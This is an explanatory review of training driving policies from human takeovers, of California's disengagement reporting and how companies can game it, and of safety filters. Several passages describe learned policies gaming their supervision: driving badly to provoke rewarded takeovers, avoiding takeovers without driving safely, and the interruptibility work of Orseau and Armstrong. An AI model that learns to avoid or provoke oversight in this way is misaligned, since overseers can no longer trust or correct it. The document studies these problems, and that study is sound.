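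Rewarding the policy when the person drives creates the opposite problem. In *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025) tried a reward of +1 for every step the person drove. The policy learned to drive badly because that made the person take over, which earned the reward.

Ordinary reinforcement learning can't solve this by giving the rejected action a reward of −1, because it works out an action's value from the state that followed, and the car never carried out the rejected action. Observing what would have followed would mean letting the car hit the van.

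### A correction as a demonstration

Other methods train the policy to copy the person instead of using the penalty. The simplest, behavioural cloning, trains it to reproduce recorded human driving. This works poorly once small errors take the car where the person never drove, such as half a metre from the kerb, because the policy has no example to copy there.

DAgger collects examples in those places because, at each step, the program chooses at random between the expert's action and the policy's. When Kelly and colleagues used it for comparison, the probability of choosing the expert's action fell from 85% in the first round of training to 44% by the fifth. In simulation, DAgger's policies became unstable in the later rounds, which Kelly and colleagues suspect was due to the lag that experts perceive.

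HG-DAgger's training began with 10,000 examples of ordinary driving. Each of five rounds then added about 2,000 examples from takeovers, though the last added fewer because the expert seldom had to take over. The added examples came only from stretches in which the expert had full control and was bringing the car back to safety.

In the real-world trial, a safety driver watched the car throughout while an expert taught the policy using a second steering wheel and set of pedals. The car had to weave between parked cars about 30 metres apart, which existed only in software and appeared on the expert's display. This arrangement is sensible because the expert can take over late without the car hitting anything, and the safety driver does not have to teach.

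HG-DAgger uses the timing of takeovers to set an uncertainty threshold. It trains several networks at once and uses their disagreement to measure the policy's uncertainty. It logs the uncertainty at each takeover and sets the threshold to the average over the last quarter of the log, because the policies at that stage were closest to the final one. Kelly and colleagues propose handing control to a more cautious controller when uncertainty exceeds this threshold, but they had not yet tested the idea.

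As a policy improves, takeovers become a tiny part of the data, so intervention-weighted regression (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2020) gives them more weight. Suppose 30 of 1,000 recorded steps come from takeovers. If the program draws half of each training batch from those 30, each takeover step counts about 32 times as much as an ordinary step.

Starting with demonstrations and adding takeovers later can also save human effort. Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues taught a simulated drone to land on a small platform this way, using 32% less human data on average than with demonstrations alone (*Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems*, 2018).

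These copying methods all train the policy to steer left at the van, but none of them marks its own action, driving straight on, as a mistake. The policy stops driving straight on only because it has learned to steer left instead.

### Using the rejection and the correction together

Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, combined the two in a method called HACO. (This is a different Li from the one who led the campus trial in Tianjin.) HACO learns a value Q(s, a), a number saying how good action a is in state s, and during takeovers the program trains Q to make

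$$Q(s,a_n)-Q(s,a_h)$$

as small as possible. The person's action goes up in value and the policy's goes down. Li, Peng and Zhou call Q a proxy value because it stands in for the total reward that ordinary reinforcement learning would estimate.

On its own this has the same flaw as rewarding the person's driving, because states in which somebody takes over come to look attractive. HACO therefore adds a cost at the first step of each takeover:

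$$C=1-\frac{a_n\cdot a_h}{\lVert a_n\rVert\,\lVert a_h\rVert}$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two actions, so C is 0 when they point the same way and 2 when they point in opposite directions. Each action is a pair of numbers from −1 to 1, the first for steering and the second for acceleration. If the policy proposes (0, 0.5), accelerating straight ahead, and the person does (−0.3, −0.5), braking and steering left, C is about 1.9.

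The formula compares the directions of the policy's and the person's actions but ignores their sizes. If the policy brakes gently, (0, −0.1), and the person brakes as hard as possible, (0, −1), the cost is zero. Braking ten times too gently is one of the more dangerous driving errors, and only the value term corrects it.

The cost does matter, though. When Huang and colleagues removed it from HAIM-DRL, which builds on HACO, the car tended to drive straight at the edge of the road, and success fell from 85% to 2%. HAIM-DRL also uses a standard car-following model to predict how sudden changes of speed would disturb the cars behind, and penalises changes that would do so. This penalty made traffic smoother but left the success rate unchanged.

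### Proxy value propagation

HACO's formula can push the two values apart without limit. Peng and colleagues replaced it with fixed targets, which is the main idea of proxy value propagation. The person's action should have the value +1 and the rejected action −1. Over all the steps in which the person is driving, the program reduces

$$J_{\text{label}}=\mathbb{E}\big[(Q(s,a_h)-1)^2+(Q(s,a_n)+1)^2\big]$$

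Most steps have no takeover and so no label. To give them values, the program also reduces a temporal-difference loss, over all steps:

$$J_{\text{TD}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-\gamma\max_{a'}\hat{Q}(s',a')\big)^2\Big]$$

Temporal-difference learning trains the value of an action to match a target based on the next state. Here the target is γ times the value of the best action in that state. Q̂, a slowly updated copy of Q, keeps the target steady. The target would normally also include the step's reward, but this method uses none.

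With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a step that leads to a state where the best action is worth 1 is worth 0.99, and the step before that is worth 0.98. This spreads the labels back to states where nobody took over. When Peng and colleagues removed the loss that does this, success in the simulator fell from 86% to 22%.

H-DSAC, the method that Li and colleagues used on campus roads in Tianjin, replaces the single value with a normal distribution that has mean Q and standard deviation σ. Each squared error then takes the form

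$$\frac{(\text{target}-Q)^2}{2\sigma^2}+\ln\sigma$$

The target is 1 for the person's action and −1 for the rejected one. The first term makes errors count less where σ is large, and ln σ stops the program from making σ large everywhere. If Q is 0.2 and the target is 1, the push on Q is four times as strong with σ = 0.5 as with σ = 1, so the program changes its estimate less in situations where outcomes vary a lot.

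For steps without a label, the target is

$$y=\gamma\big(Z(s',a')-\alpha\ln\pi(a'\mid s')\big)$$

Here a′ is an action drawn from the current policy, Z is a random draw from its value distribution, and the term with α rewards the policy for keeping some randomness. The total loss adds the label losses to this one, and the policy then learns to choose actions with high Q while staying somewhat random. (In the printed gradient for the rejected action the error is 1 − Q, the same as for the person's action. A label of −1 would give 1 + Q, so this is presumably a slip.)

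A consequence of the targets appears late in a takeover. Suppose the driver has passed the van but keeps control for another two seconds, and the policy now proposes exactly what the driver is doing. The same action then gets both labels, and the loss is

$$(Q-1)^2+(Q+1)^2=2Q^2+2$$

which is smallest at Q = 0. A correct action loses its value of 1 because the driver was slow to hand back control.

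### Results in simulators

These are the success rates that three groups reported in the same driving simulator, MetaDrive, after 30,000 to 51,000 steps of training:

| Method | Peng and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 5% | 4% | 30% |
| Intervention-weighted regression | 47% | 61% | 70% |
| HACO | 14% | 83% | – |
| Proxy value propagation | 86% | – | 80% |
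| HAIM-DRL | – | 85% | – |
| H-DSAC | – | – | 83% |

All of these methods learn from far less driving than reinforcement learning without human supervision, which Li and colleagues ran for a million steps without exceeding 77%. In H-DSAC's training, a person drove 14,800 of the 50,000 steps. One supervisor with seven years of driving experience trained Huang and colleagues' HAIM-DRL in about 65 minutes and drove roughly a quarter of the steps.

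The differences between the newer methods are too small to mean much. H-DSAC beat proxy value propagation by three percentage points, with standard deviations of five and three points over three runs each. HACO scored 14% in one study and 83% in another, a far larger gap than any group found between its own method and the next best. The two studies used different people and different controls, a keyboard in the first and a steering wheel in the second. Groups also often ran the human-supervised comparisons only once.

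A run counts as a success if the car reaches its destination, apparently even if it hits things on the way. The policy trained with proxy value propagation averaged 0.9 collisions per test run, HAIM-DRL 0.76 and H-DSAC 0.31. The human drivers in the studies by Peng's and Li's groups averaged 0.39, but the human in Huang's study averaged 0.03. A policy that reaches its destination 85% of the time but averages three collisions in every four runs is much better at making progress than at driving safely.

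### Results on real vehicles

The campus trial of H-DSAC ran for 100,000 steps, which works out to 2.8 hours, although Li and colleagues describe it as about two. The policy received the vehicle's speed and position in its lane, 240 distances to surrounding objects and the next 30 points on its route. Li and colleagues do not say how many people supervised the trial.

For the first 10,000 steps, or 17 minutes, the vehicle behaved almost at random and the driver took over often. By 40,000 steps it could drive straight, though its speed oscillated. At about 50,000 steps the team introduced harder situations with pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles, and takeovers became much more frequent, then fell again. By 80,000 steps the vehicle could complete the route unaided. It later drove a second route it had not trained on, including a busy junction.

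These are impressive results for under three hours of driving, but Li and colleagues describe single drives and don't say how many test runs they made. A policy that fails at a junction one time in five would usually get through it on a single drive.

Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, trained a four-wheeled delivery robot and a four-legged robot while a person supervised by joystick. Each task took 2,000 steps at five steps a second, or about 7 minutes of supervision and 15 minutes in all. Their method, PVP4Real, extends proxy value propagation with a term that makes the policy copy the person directly.

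The delivery robot learned to drive along a corridor 2.5 metres wide from camera and depth images. In each test it had 20 attempts:

| Task | Behavioural cloning | PVP4Real |
|---|---|---|
| Driving straight | 25% | 100% |
| Passing fixed obstacles | 50% | 85% |
| Passing a walking person | 45% | 90% |
| Stopping when a person suddenly appears | 60% | 100% |

In a second task, following a person across an empty car park, PVP4Real succeeded in 80% to 100% of attempts with the delivery robot and in all attempts with the four-legged one. The four-legged robot could also follow a person who turned sharply, although nobody had shown it how.

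Twenty attempts cannot show that a robot is safe around people, because a robot that fails 14% of the time would still succeed in all 20 about 5% of the time. Failing twice in 20 attempts to pass a walking person may be acceptable for a small robot in a corridor, but not for a car.

| Trial on real hardware | Vehicle | Human supervision |
|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger, 2018 | Car, with simulated obstacles | Two people: a safety driver and an expert |
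| H-DSAC, 2025 | Ground vehicle on campus roads | A driver; total number of people not stated |
| PVP4Real, 2025 | Delivery robot and four-legged robot | A person with a joystick |

The studies of HACO, HAIM-DRL and proxy value propagation used only simulators and games.

### Blame for the wrong action

A driver needs time to notice a fault, so the action just before a takeover is often not the one that caused it. Suppose a policy fails to move out for a van when it should. Two seconds later the driver takes over, but by then the policy has correctly begun to brake.

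If the takeover brings a penalty, the discount factor determines how much of it reaches each earlier action. At ten steps a second, the action two seconds earlier is 20 steps back and gets 0.99²⁰, or 0.82, of the penalty:

| Time before the takeover | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 s | 0.95 | 0.59 |
| 2 s | 0.82 | 0.12 |
| 5 s | 0.61 | 0.01 |

The harmless braking gets nearly the full penalty, and the mistake gets less. With γ = 0.9, the value Wayve used for its reward, the mistake gets almost none.

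The program can learn to resolve this if it has enough examples. On other trips the policy may happen to move out in time and avoid the takeover, so the program can compare a penalty of 0.82 with one of zero. At the last moment every action leads to a takeover, so the penalty gives no reason to prefer one. But a policy that learns from a few dozen takeovers will rarely have tried both moving out in time and not doing so at the same van.

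Li, Peng and Zhou designed HACO's cost with this delay in mind. They point out that by the time the person reacts, the policy may be doing what would save the car. In the van example, the policy and the driver are both braking, so the cosine cost is close to zero and the braking is not penalized. The mistake isn't penalized either, because 0.82 times a cost near zero is still near zero.

Proxy value propagation can give a positive value to the action that caused a takeover. It gives −1 only to proposals the policy makes after the person has taken over, so the earlier action has no label. That action gets its value from the state it led to, where the person demonstrated an action worth +1. Taken literally, the formula with the maximum gives the mistake a value of 0.82.

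In H-DSAC, the sign of the value given to a mistake that leads to a takeover depends on how far training has progressed. While the policy would still repeat the action the driver rejected, the state before the takeover has a low value, and so does the mistake that led to it. Once the policy has learned the driver's rescue, both have a high value. This makes some sense, because a situation is less dangerous for a car that can get out of it. But the policy may learn to swerve round the van at the last moment, as the driver did, instead of learning to move out earlier, which would be better.

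Other methods try to allow for the delay. According to Peng, Liu and Zhou, Expert Intervention Learning, which also copies the policy's own uninterrupted driving, needs a carefully tuned setting to exclude the actions that led to a takeover. An earlier method, COACH, explicitly accounts for people's delay, but Peng and colleagues acknowledge that proxy value propagation does not.

An automated supervisor avoids the problem of late corrections. In the Tianjin group's 2026 trial, the safety filter that replaced the driver corrected proposals before the vehicle carried them out, so each correction applied to the proposal that needed it. Peng, Liu and Zhou also used a trained program as the supervisor in their simulator tests. It took over as soon as it assigned the policy's action a low probability, so those results are a poor guide to learning from people, who react late.

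### What silence means, and who is watching

Peng and colleagues treat steps without a takeover as matching the person's preferences and assume the person is attentive throughout. If the person's attention fades, dangerous driving enters the data as approved.

If a policy does something dangerous in 5% of situations and the safety driver catches 90% of these, about 0.5% of the situations without a takeover are dangerous. If the driver catches only half, the share is 2.6%, five times as high, and the data contain no sign of the change.

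The takeover rate is ambiguous for the same reason. It fell during the campus trial, which could mean that the policy improved or that the driver got tired. In laboratory vigilance experiments, most of the decline in vigilance comes within 35 minutes, and this trial lasted nearly three hours. Takeovers jumped after 83 minutes, when the harder traffic arrived, which is good evidence that the driver was still responding then, but there is no similar check for the final hour.

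People take over in different ways. Huang and colleagues asked one participant to try two styles. Frequent short takeovers produced a policy that succeeded in 85% of test runs, compared with 40% for a few long ones. Changing safety drivers halfway through training may therefore change what the policy learns.

The policy's behaviour affects how well people can supervise it. Peng and colleagues removed the random noise from their policy because supervisors found a jittery car exhausting to watch and correct. In a second simulator, CARLA, the version with noise needed almost twice as much human driving and succeeded in 20% of test runs, compared with 73% without it. H-DSAC, however, kept randomness in its policy when driving on a road with pedestrians.

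The program also has no record of which takeovers were unnecessary. If a nervous driver takes over every time the car comes within two metres of a cyclist, the policy learns to keep two metres away, even if it would have passed safely at one and a half. This error makes the policy more cautious, but a driver who trusts the car too much has the opposite effect.

### Learning to drive safely, or to avoid takeovers?

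Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), studied how interruptions distort learning. In their example, a warehouse robot can sort boxes inside or earn a larger reward by fetching boxes from outside, but on rainy days a person has to carry it back in. With assumed rewards of 1 for fetching and 0.6 for sorting, and rain half the time, fetching earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors even on sunny days.

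They call a learner safely interruptible if interruptions do not stop it from learning the behaviour that would be best without them. It should learn neither to avoid interruptions nor to seek them. Some standard algorithms already have this property, depending on how they estimate the value of the next state. These are the targets that two common methods use:

$$\text{Sarsa: } r+\gamma\,Q(s',a'_{\text{taken}})\qquad\qquad \text{Q-learning: } r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

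Sarsa updates its value estimates using the next action the robot actually took, so if a person forced that action, the interruption lowers the estimated value of everything that led up to it. Q-learning uses the best available action, whoever was in control, so the interruption leaves no bias. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions, and that a small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too.

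A driving policy cannot disable the override because it controls only steering and speed. But it can learn to avoid or provoke takeovers, the two distortions that Orseau and Armstrong wanted to rule out. Both have appeared in driving simulators, where the car that did not move avoided takeovers and the one that drove at the edge of the road provoked them.

Their solution of ignoring takeovers works when a takeover has nothing to do with the policy's driving. When Wayve's safety driver cancelled an episode because another motorist needed the road, this kept the interruption from affecting what the policy learned, as Q-learning's update does automatically. When a takeover does reveal a fault, ignoring it discards information the policy could learn from. The proof also assumes a reward that describes the task. H-DSAC and its relatives have no reward, so they would have nothing to learn from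 without takeovers.

The proof also requires the robot to keep exploring forever and the person to sometimes fail to interrupt it, so that the robot can learn what happens when it carries on. In a warehouse, the robot would only get wet, but on a road the safety driver would occasionally have to let the car drive at a cyclist.

Avoiding takeovers differs from driving safely because real supervisors miss some faults. Training removes the faults they notice and leaves the rest. Suppose a policy has 100 faults, and the driver always notices 90 of them and never notices the other 10. Training on takeovers could remove all 90, and the takeover rate would then be zero. The policy would be much safer without a driver, but no safer with one, because the driver was already catching those 90 faults and would still miss the other 10.

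In practice, a driver who misses a fault on one trip may catch it on the next, so over many trips most such faults would eventually lead to a takeover. The faults left in the policy would be those that drivers consistently overlook, such as passing a little too close to a parked car whose door might open.

The two skills can be separated in the simulator studies because collisions are counted directly, with nobody supervising the test. The campus trial's team could have used the vehicle's distance measurements to report how close it came to pedestrians as training went on.

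## Do disengagement counts measure safety?

Takeovers may become less frequent because the policy under test has improved or because its safety driver has become less watchful. For about a decade, California collected something close to a takeover count from every company testing automated cars on its roads, and journalists and campaigners used the figures to compare the companies.

### How a log entry became a ranking

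Under the old rule in the California Code of Regulations, a company with a testing permit had to send the DMV a report each year covering December to November. For every disengagement, the company had to give the type of road, a plain-language account of the cause, and whether the system, the safety driver, a remote operator or a passenger had switched the automation off. It also had to report how many miles each car had driven itself each month. It did not have to report how fast the car was going or how close it had come to hitting anything.

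Anyone could divide the miles by the disengagements to get "miles per disengagement", and little else was public. In the Verge article *California's self-driving car reports are imperfect, but they're better than nothing*, Hawkins called the reports the public's best glimpse of a slow and often opaque process.

These are the three highest scores among the well-known developers in the reports for the year to November 2019:

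| Company | Miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | 108,300 | 6 | 18,050 |
| Waymo | 1.45 million | 110 | 13,219 |
| Cruise | 831,000 | 68 | 12,221 |

Baidu, a Chinese search company, ranked first in miles per disengagement, with about a thirteenth of Waymo's mileage. Its average had risen nearly ninetyfold from about 206 miles a year earlier. Even if we take the counts at face value, Baidu's six disengagements are too few to show that it did better than Waymo. At Waymo's rate, we would expect Baidu's cars to have about 8.2 disengagements in 108,300 miles, and they would have six or fewer by chance about 29% of the time.

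That year Waymo said publicly that the metric gave no relevant insight into its system. Hawkins, in *Everyone hates California's self-driving car reports*, described the reports as a reminder of how few ways there are to measure the success of these vehicles.

People continued to use disengagement counts. California DMV (2026) published the latest annual reports in February 2026, covering more than 9 million test miles. RV Travel's *Self-driving vehicles log 9 million miles in a year on California roads* noted that regulators meant the reports to provide transparency, not to rank companies. But Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group opposed to liability rules that Uber had proposed, pointed out that Nuro, Uber's partner in a planned robotaxi service, had fallen from 2,044 to 646 miles per disengagement in a year. Nuro's software may have got worse, but the score would also fall if its cars had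 moved to harder streets or its safety drivers had become more careful.

### The same software with different scores

The choice of route can change the score more than the software does. Suppose a system needs a takeover every 5,000 miles on freeways and every 500 miles on city streets (both assumed). These are the scores of two companies that run this same system for 10,000 miles:

| | Freeway miles | City miles | Takeovers | Miles per disengagement |
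|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 9,000 | 1,000 | 1.8 + 2 = 3.8 | about 2,630 |
| Company B | 1,000 | 9,000 | 0.2 + 18 = 18.2 | about 550 |

The old reports gave the road type for each disengagement but not for the miles driven, so readers could not adjust disengagement rates for road type. San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA (2025), asked the state to collect mileage by county and large city because driving environments differ widely.

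The definition also left companies to decide afterwards whether "safe operation of the vehicle" had required a takeover, and so whether it counted. When California drafted an earlier set of rules, the AAA motoring clubs asked the state's DMV to give companies more direction so that their reports would be more specific and consistent.

Miles per disengagement counts every disengagement the same, however serious. In October 2021, according to the California State Assembly, a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign less than 2.5 seconds after its automated driving system shut itself down over a tiny rounding discrepancy. A shutdown like that counts the same as a safety driver taking the wheel early because a cyclist looked unsteady.

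Companies with a permit to deploy their cars commercially did not have to report disengagements in that service, so the reports left out their most mature driving. According to the Assembly's paper, Waymo, which has such a permit, drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and September 2025, compared with the 9 million test miles in the latest annual reports. A bill in the California Legislature's 2023–2024 session would have extended the reports to deployed vehicles, but it did not become law.

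Testing in another state had the same effect. Uber moved its test cars to Arizona in December 2016, after California revoked their registrations because the company had refused to apply for a testing permit. Arizona had no disengagement reports. Pony.ai later moved its operations out of California too and now runs them in China.

### Two safety drivers, 10,000 miles

More worryingly, a company can improve its disengagement count by supervising its cars less well. Suppose two safety drivers each cover 10,000 miles with the same software, which creates four real hazards in that distance. The cautious driver takes over 20 times, in all four hazards and in 16 situations that the car would have handled. A manager has told the other driver to hold off unless a takeover is clearly necessary, so that driver takes over three times and misses one of the hazards.

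| | Cautious driver | Driver told to hold off |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers | 20 | 3 |
| Needless takeovers | 16 | 0 |
| Hazards missed | 0 | 1 |
| Miles per disengagement | 500 | about 3,330 |

The score rises almost sevenfold while safety falls. If we also assume that one in ten missed hazards ends in a collision, the second driver's car would crash about once every 100,000 miles and the first driver's would not crash at all.

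An obvious repair is to remove the needless takeovers, but this does not solve the problem. The cautious driver would then have four takeovers, or 2,500 miles each, and the other driver would still have three, or 3,330. In general, if the software creates H hazards in M miles, the driver misses a fraction m of them and also makes F needless takeovers, then

$$\text{miles per disengagement}=\frac{M}{(1-m)H+F}$$

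Better software lowers H, which raises the score as it should. But the score also rises when m rises, and classifying takeovers more carefully can't fix that, because a missed hazard leaves no takeover to classify. To estimate m, a company would have to review a random sample of driving without takeovers.

Good supervision at speed includes some takeovers that turn out to be unnecessary, and these count against the company when safety is measured by disengagements. A manager who thinks safety drivers are too nervous may still find it sensible to tell them to hold off on taking over.

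The count can still be useful inside one company. If the same drivers cover the same routes under the same instructions, m and F may stay roughly constant, and a change in the score probably reflects a change in the software. Wayve's comparison of policies trained on different amounts of data is closer to this use than to a ranking. But drivers may relax as the software improves, which would make the improvement look larger than it is.

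### What companies did to the number

The best-documented way to change a disengagement count is to change which events are included. Google, whose car project became Waymo, explained in its first report to the DMV that its safety drivers took over many times a day and that it reported only some of these events. After a driver took over, Google replayed the situation in a simulator to determine whether the takeover had been necessary for safety. It reported 341 disengagements over about 424,000 miles up to November 2015. Drivers had initiated 69 of these for safety reasons, and in 13 of those 69, the simulated car would have hit something.

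This is a reasonable way to remove needless takeovers, and in some ways the 13 simulated contacts are more informative than the total. But the result depends on the assumptions built into the simulator about how pedestrians and other drivers would have behaved, and the company that runs the simulator benefits from a low count.

Apple's change of method shows how much the counting rule can affect the number of disengagements. Until June 2018 it counted every takeover and every software shutdown. From July it counted only "important" disengagements, those that might have led to a safety problem or a breach of traffic rules.

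| Apple's test driving | Miles | Disengagements counted | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2017 to June 2018, everything counted | about 24,600 | about 76,600 | 0.3 |
| July to November 2018, only "important" ones | about 56,100 | 28 | about 2,000 |

Apple's score rose more than six-thousandfold, far more than its software could have improved over that summer. Apple clearly reclassified its disengagements, but this does not prove deception, because it told the DMV about the new criterion and the law had arguably never required it to report the thousands of routine events.

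It is harder to establish that companies chose easy miles to improve their scores. Kyle Vogt, a co-founder of Cruise, argued in a January 2020 article, "The Disengagement Myth", that driving on wide suburban roads is not comparable to driving in a chaotic city centre. He had an interest in saying so, because Cruise tested in San Francisco and its rivals did much of their driving elsewhere. A company may also begin on easy roads out of caution, as it should, so choosing them does not prove that it was trying to improve its score.

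There was reportedly pressure at Uber to reduce takeovers before the Tempe crash, although Arizona published no ranking of companies. The New York Times reported in March 2018, days after the crash, that Uber's cars in Arizona were struggling to meet an internal target of 13 miles per takeover, when Waymo was reporting about 5,600 in California. It also reported that managers wanted the chief executive to have a ride without glitches during a visit planned for April.

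Firmer evidence comes from the NTSB, which found that Uber expected its safety drivers to intervene only when a collision was imminent. This instruction is close to the one in the worked example and probably lowered the disengagement count. But the NTSB did not find that Uber gave the instruction to lower the count, and a company might want fewer takeovers to see what its software would do. The instruction does not explain the Tempe crash, because the safety driver was looking down.

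### How many miles would be enough?

Deaths and serious injuries are much harder to reclassify than disengagements, but they are rare. If deaths happen at an average rate of λ per mile, the probability of seeing none in N miles is

$$P(0)=e^{-\lambda N}$$

The highest rate that is still compatible with zero deaths, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this probability is 5%. Solving e^(−λN) = 0.05 gives λN = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so the bound is

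$$\lambda\le\frac{3}{N}$$

In *Driving to Safety*, a study for the US research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are no worse than human drivers. They based this on the American rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

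This is the easiest case, because a single death would raise the mileage required. To estimate the rate to within 20%, a company would have to observe about 96 deaths, since the uncertainty in a count of k rare events is about 1.96/√k of the count. At the human fatality rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

These are the bounds for some smaller distances, supposing that nobody died in any of them:

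| Miles without a death | Highest compatible rate, deaths per 100 million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 (needed in California before testing an ordinary car without a driver) | 6,000 | about 5,500 times |
| 9 million (all test miles in the latest California reports) | 33 | about 30 times |
| 275 million | 1.09 | equal |

The 50,000 miles can reveal grossly unsafe software, but they provide almost no evidence about the rate of deaths. The calculation also assumes that the rate stays constant. If the policy changes every few weeks, the mileage count restarts with each version, unless the company can argue that each version is at least as safe as the last.

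When a safety driver is in the car, a bound on the crash rate applies to the policy and the driver together. Companies and regulators therefore have good reason to want an event that is more frequent than crashes and shows what the policy would have done alone. Disengagements are frequent and do concern the policy, but they could stand in for crashes only if the ratio between the two stayed constant. Telling drivers to wait longer before taking over changes that ratio immediately.

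Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot demonstrate safety and that developers also need other methods, such as simulation. Collisions and injuries are more common than deaths, so test driving can put useful bounds on their rates sooner. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority also wanted them reported as rates.

### California's replacement

California first planned to collect more disengagement data. In October 2024, SFMTA (2024) welcomed a draft that would have made the reports monthly instead of annual. Companies objected. The reports had faced opposition for years, and the RSI Coalition (2017) had listed them among rules it considered unrelated to safe operation.

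In December 2025, California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* (2025) proposed replacing disengagement reports with reports of system failures, and the final rules of 28 April 2026 made this change. According to the DMV, disengagements often happen for discretionary or routine reasons that do not indicate a failure, particularly with a safety driver on board, and they have the least direct connection with safety of the metrics it considered.

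The replacement for testing with a safety driver has the unwieldy name "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure". The dynamic driving task is the moment-to-moment work of driving, such as steering, braking and watching for hazards. The company must report when a safety driver takes over in response to a malfunction that prevents the ADS from reliably doing its share of that work. The other new reports cover different events:

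| Report | What triggers it | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| System failure | A takeover in response to a malfunction | Testing with a safety driver; also Level 3 cars in commercial use |
| Immobilisation | A driverless car stops in a traffic lane and someone has to retrieve or drive it | Driverless testing and commercial service |
| Hard braking | The car, driving itself, brakes at more than 5 m/s² for at least 0.5 seconds and loses at least 3 m/s, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more | Testing only |
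| Mileage | Every month or quarter of automated driving | Testing and commercial service |

The reports are more detailed than before. For each system failure, the company gives the time, the latitude and longitude to four decimal places (about 11 metres), and a cause from a list that includes software, hardware, weather and other road users. For hard braking, it gives the type of object that triggered the braking, the object's distance and how fast the car was closing on it. The DMV gave companies 120 days after the rules took effect to begin reporting, which runs to late August 2026 if the rules took effect on the day of approval.

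San Francisco's agencies were not satisfied with the change. SFCTA (2025), the county authority, had asked for disengagement rates to remain a required metric, along with rates of collisions, injuries, deaths and immobilisations. In December 2025 SFMTA (2025) said it did not necessarily oppose the change but found the new category "entirely subjective" and possibly worse than the old one. It asked the DMV to publish the reporting templates so outsiders could check whether the templates removed the subjectivity.

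SFMTA also objected to the 35 mph threshold. Almost no road in San Francisco except the freeways has a limit that high, so hard braking for a pedestrian on a city street will not be reported. The agency asked the DMV to include at least the braking events that involve pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable people. The DMV justifies the threshold by saying that unexpected braking is more likely to cause a collision on faster roads. That is true of rear-end collisions, but it does not help to detect near misses with people on foot.

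### Can companies game the new reports?

The system-failure report leaves the most room for interpretation, especially for a learned policy. Suppose a policy steers towards a cyclist and the safety driver takes over. No sensor has failed, no program has crashed, and the network has computed exactly what its parameters determine. One company could call this a failure because the car was not driving reliably, while another could call it a single poor decision by a working system, because the definition refers to reliable performance "on a sustained basis".

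If the second company is right, the event may not appear in any report. It is not an immobilisation, because that category covers only driverless cars. If the safety driver brakes hard, the car is no longer driving itself, so the braking is presumably not reportable either. If the driver prevents a collision, there is none to report. The Tempe software made this kind of mistake when it misjudged Herzberg's path. Had an attentive safety driver saved her, the new rules would not clearly have required a report.

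The incentive to hold off also survives, because a failure that nobody responds to does not count. In the worked example, the cautious driver's company would report four failures and the other company three, even if both classified every event honestly. (The new category does at least remove the cautious driver's 16 needless takeovers, so caution costs the company much less than it used to.)

The new rules also give companies more reason to care about the result. The old count mostly affected a company's reputation, but a company applying to extend its driverless testing, for example to new areas, must now submit its system failures from the previous year.

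Hard braking has numerical thresholds, so a company can't argue an event away, but it can change how the car drives to avoid one. Software that never brakes at more than 4.9 m/s² would never trigger a report. From 45 mph, a car with that limit needs about 41 metres to stop once the brakes are on, compared with 29 metres at 0.7 g. Nobody has shown that a company has done this to avoid reports, and it would be reckless, but Uber did limit its car's braking to avoid unnecessary hard stops. SFMTA pointed out that a hard stop may reflect either a good response to a surprise or a failure to slow down earlier, so a low count is not always a good sign.

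The definition of an immobilisation depends on whether the car can continue. SFMTA warned that a company might not count a car that waits in a lane for 10, 20 or 30 minutes for a remote assistant's answer, because the rules set no time limit on such a wait. It also objected to the phrase "active travel lane", which leaves the company to decide whether, for example, the space in front of a fire station counts.

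The mileage reports could make these counts easier to interpret, but they still give only statewide totals. SFMTA had asked again for a breakdown by county and large city, and wrote that the DMV had declined without explaining why. A company can therefore improve its rates by moving its testing from San Francisco to suburban roads, without changing its software.

Collision reports are the hardest to manipulate. The new rules extend them to commercial service and keep the federal format even if the federal government drops its own requirement. The DMV can also ask a company for more information about an incident.

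## Can a human supervisor act as the safety filter for an exploring policy?

When a policy explores on a road, something has to stop its dangerous actions before they reach the wheels. In published trials on real roads, that has mostly been a person. California's reports cannot do this because they reach the regulator after the driving is over.

### What a safety filter has to do

A safety filter must check every action the policy proposes before the vehicle carries it out, because one missed action can be enough for a crash. For each action, it must predict whether a safe fallback, such as braking to a stop, will still be possible afterward. If not, it must substitute a safe action in time.

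A control barrier function turns the prediction into arithmetic. Engineers choose a number h that stays at zero or above as long as the fallback still works, then limit how fast h may shrink. (The Tianjin group's 2026 filter applied the same idea one step at a time.)

Suppose a car is travelling at speed v towards a stationary van a distance s ahead, and the fallback is to brake at a steady rate b. The distance that would remain after an emergency stop is

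$$h=s-\frac{v^2}{2b}$$

The filter allows h to shrink by at most a fraction k of itself per second, so it accepts an acceleration a only if dh/dt ≥ −kh. The gap closes at v metres per second and the stopping distance grows at va/b, so dh/dt = −v − va/b. Rearranging gives the highest acceleration the filter will accept:

$$a\le b\left(\frac{kh}{v}-1\right)$$

These are the limits for a car still doing 45 mph, with b = 0.7 g (6.9 m/s²) and k = 1 per second (both assumed):

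| Distance to the van | h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 51 m | 10.5 m/s², more than the car can manage |
| 60 m | 31 m | 3.6 m/s² |
| 49 m | 20 m | 0: the car may not speed up |
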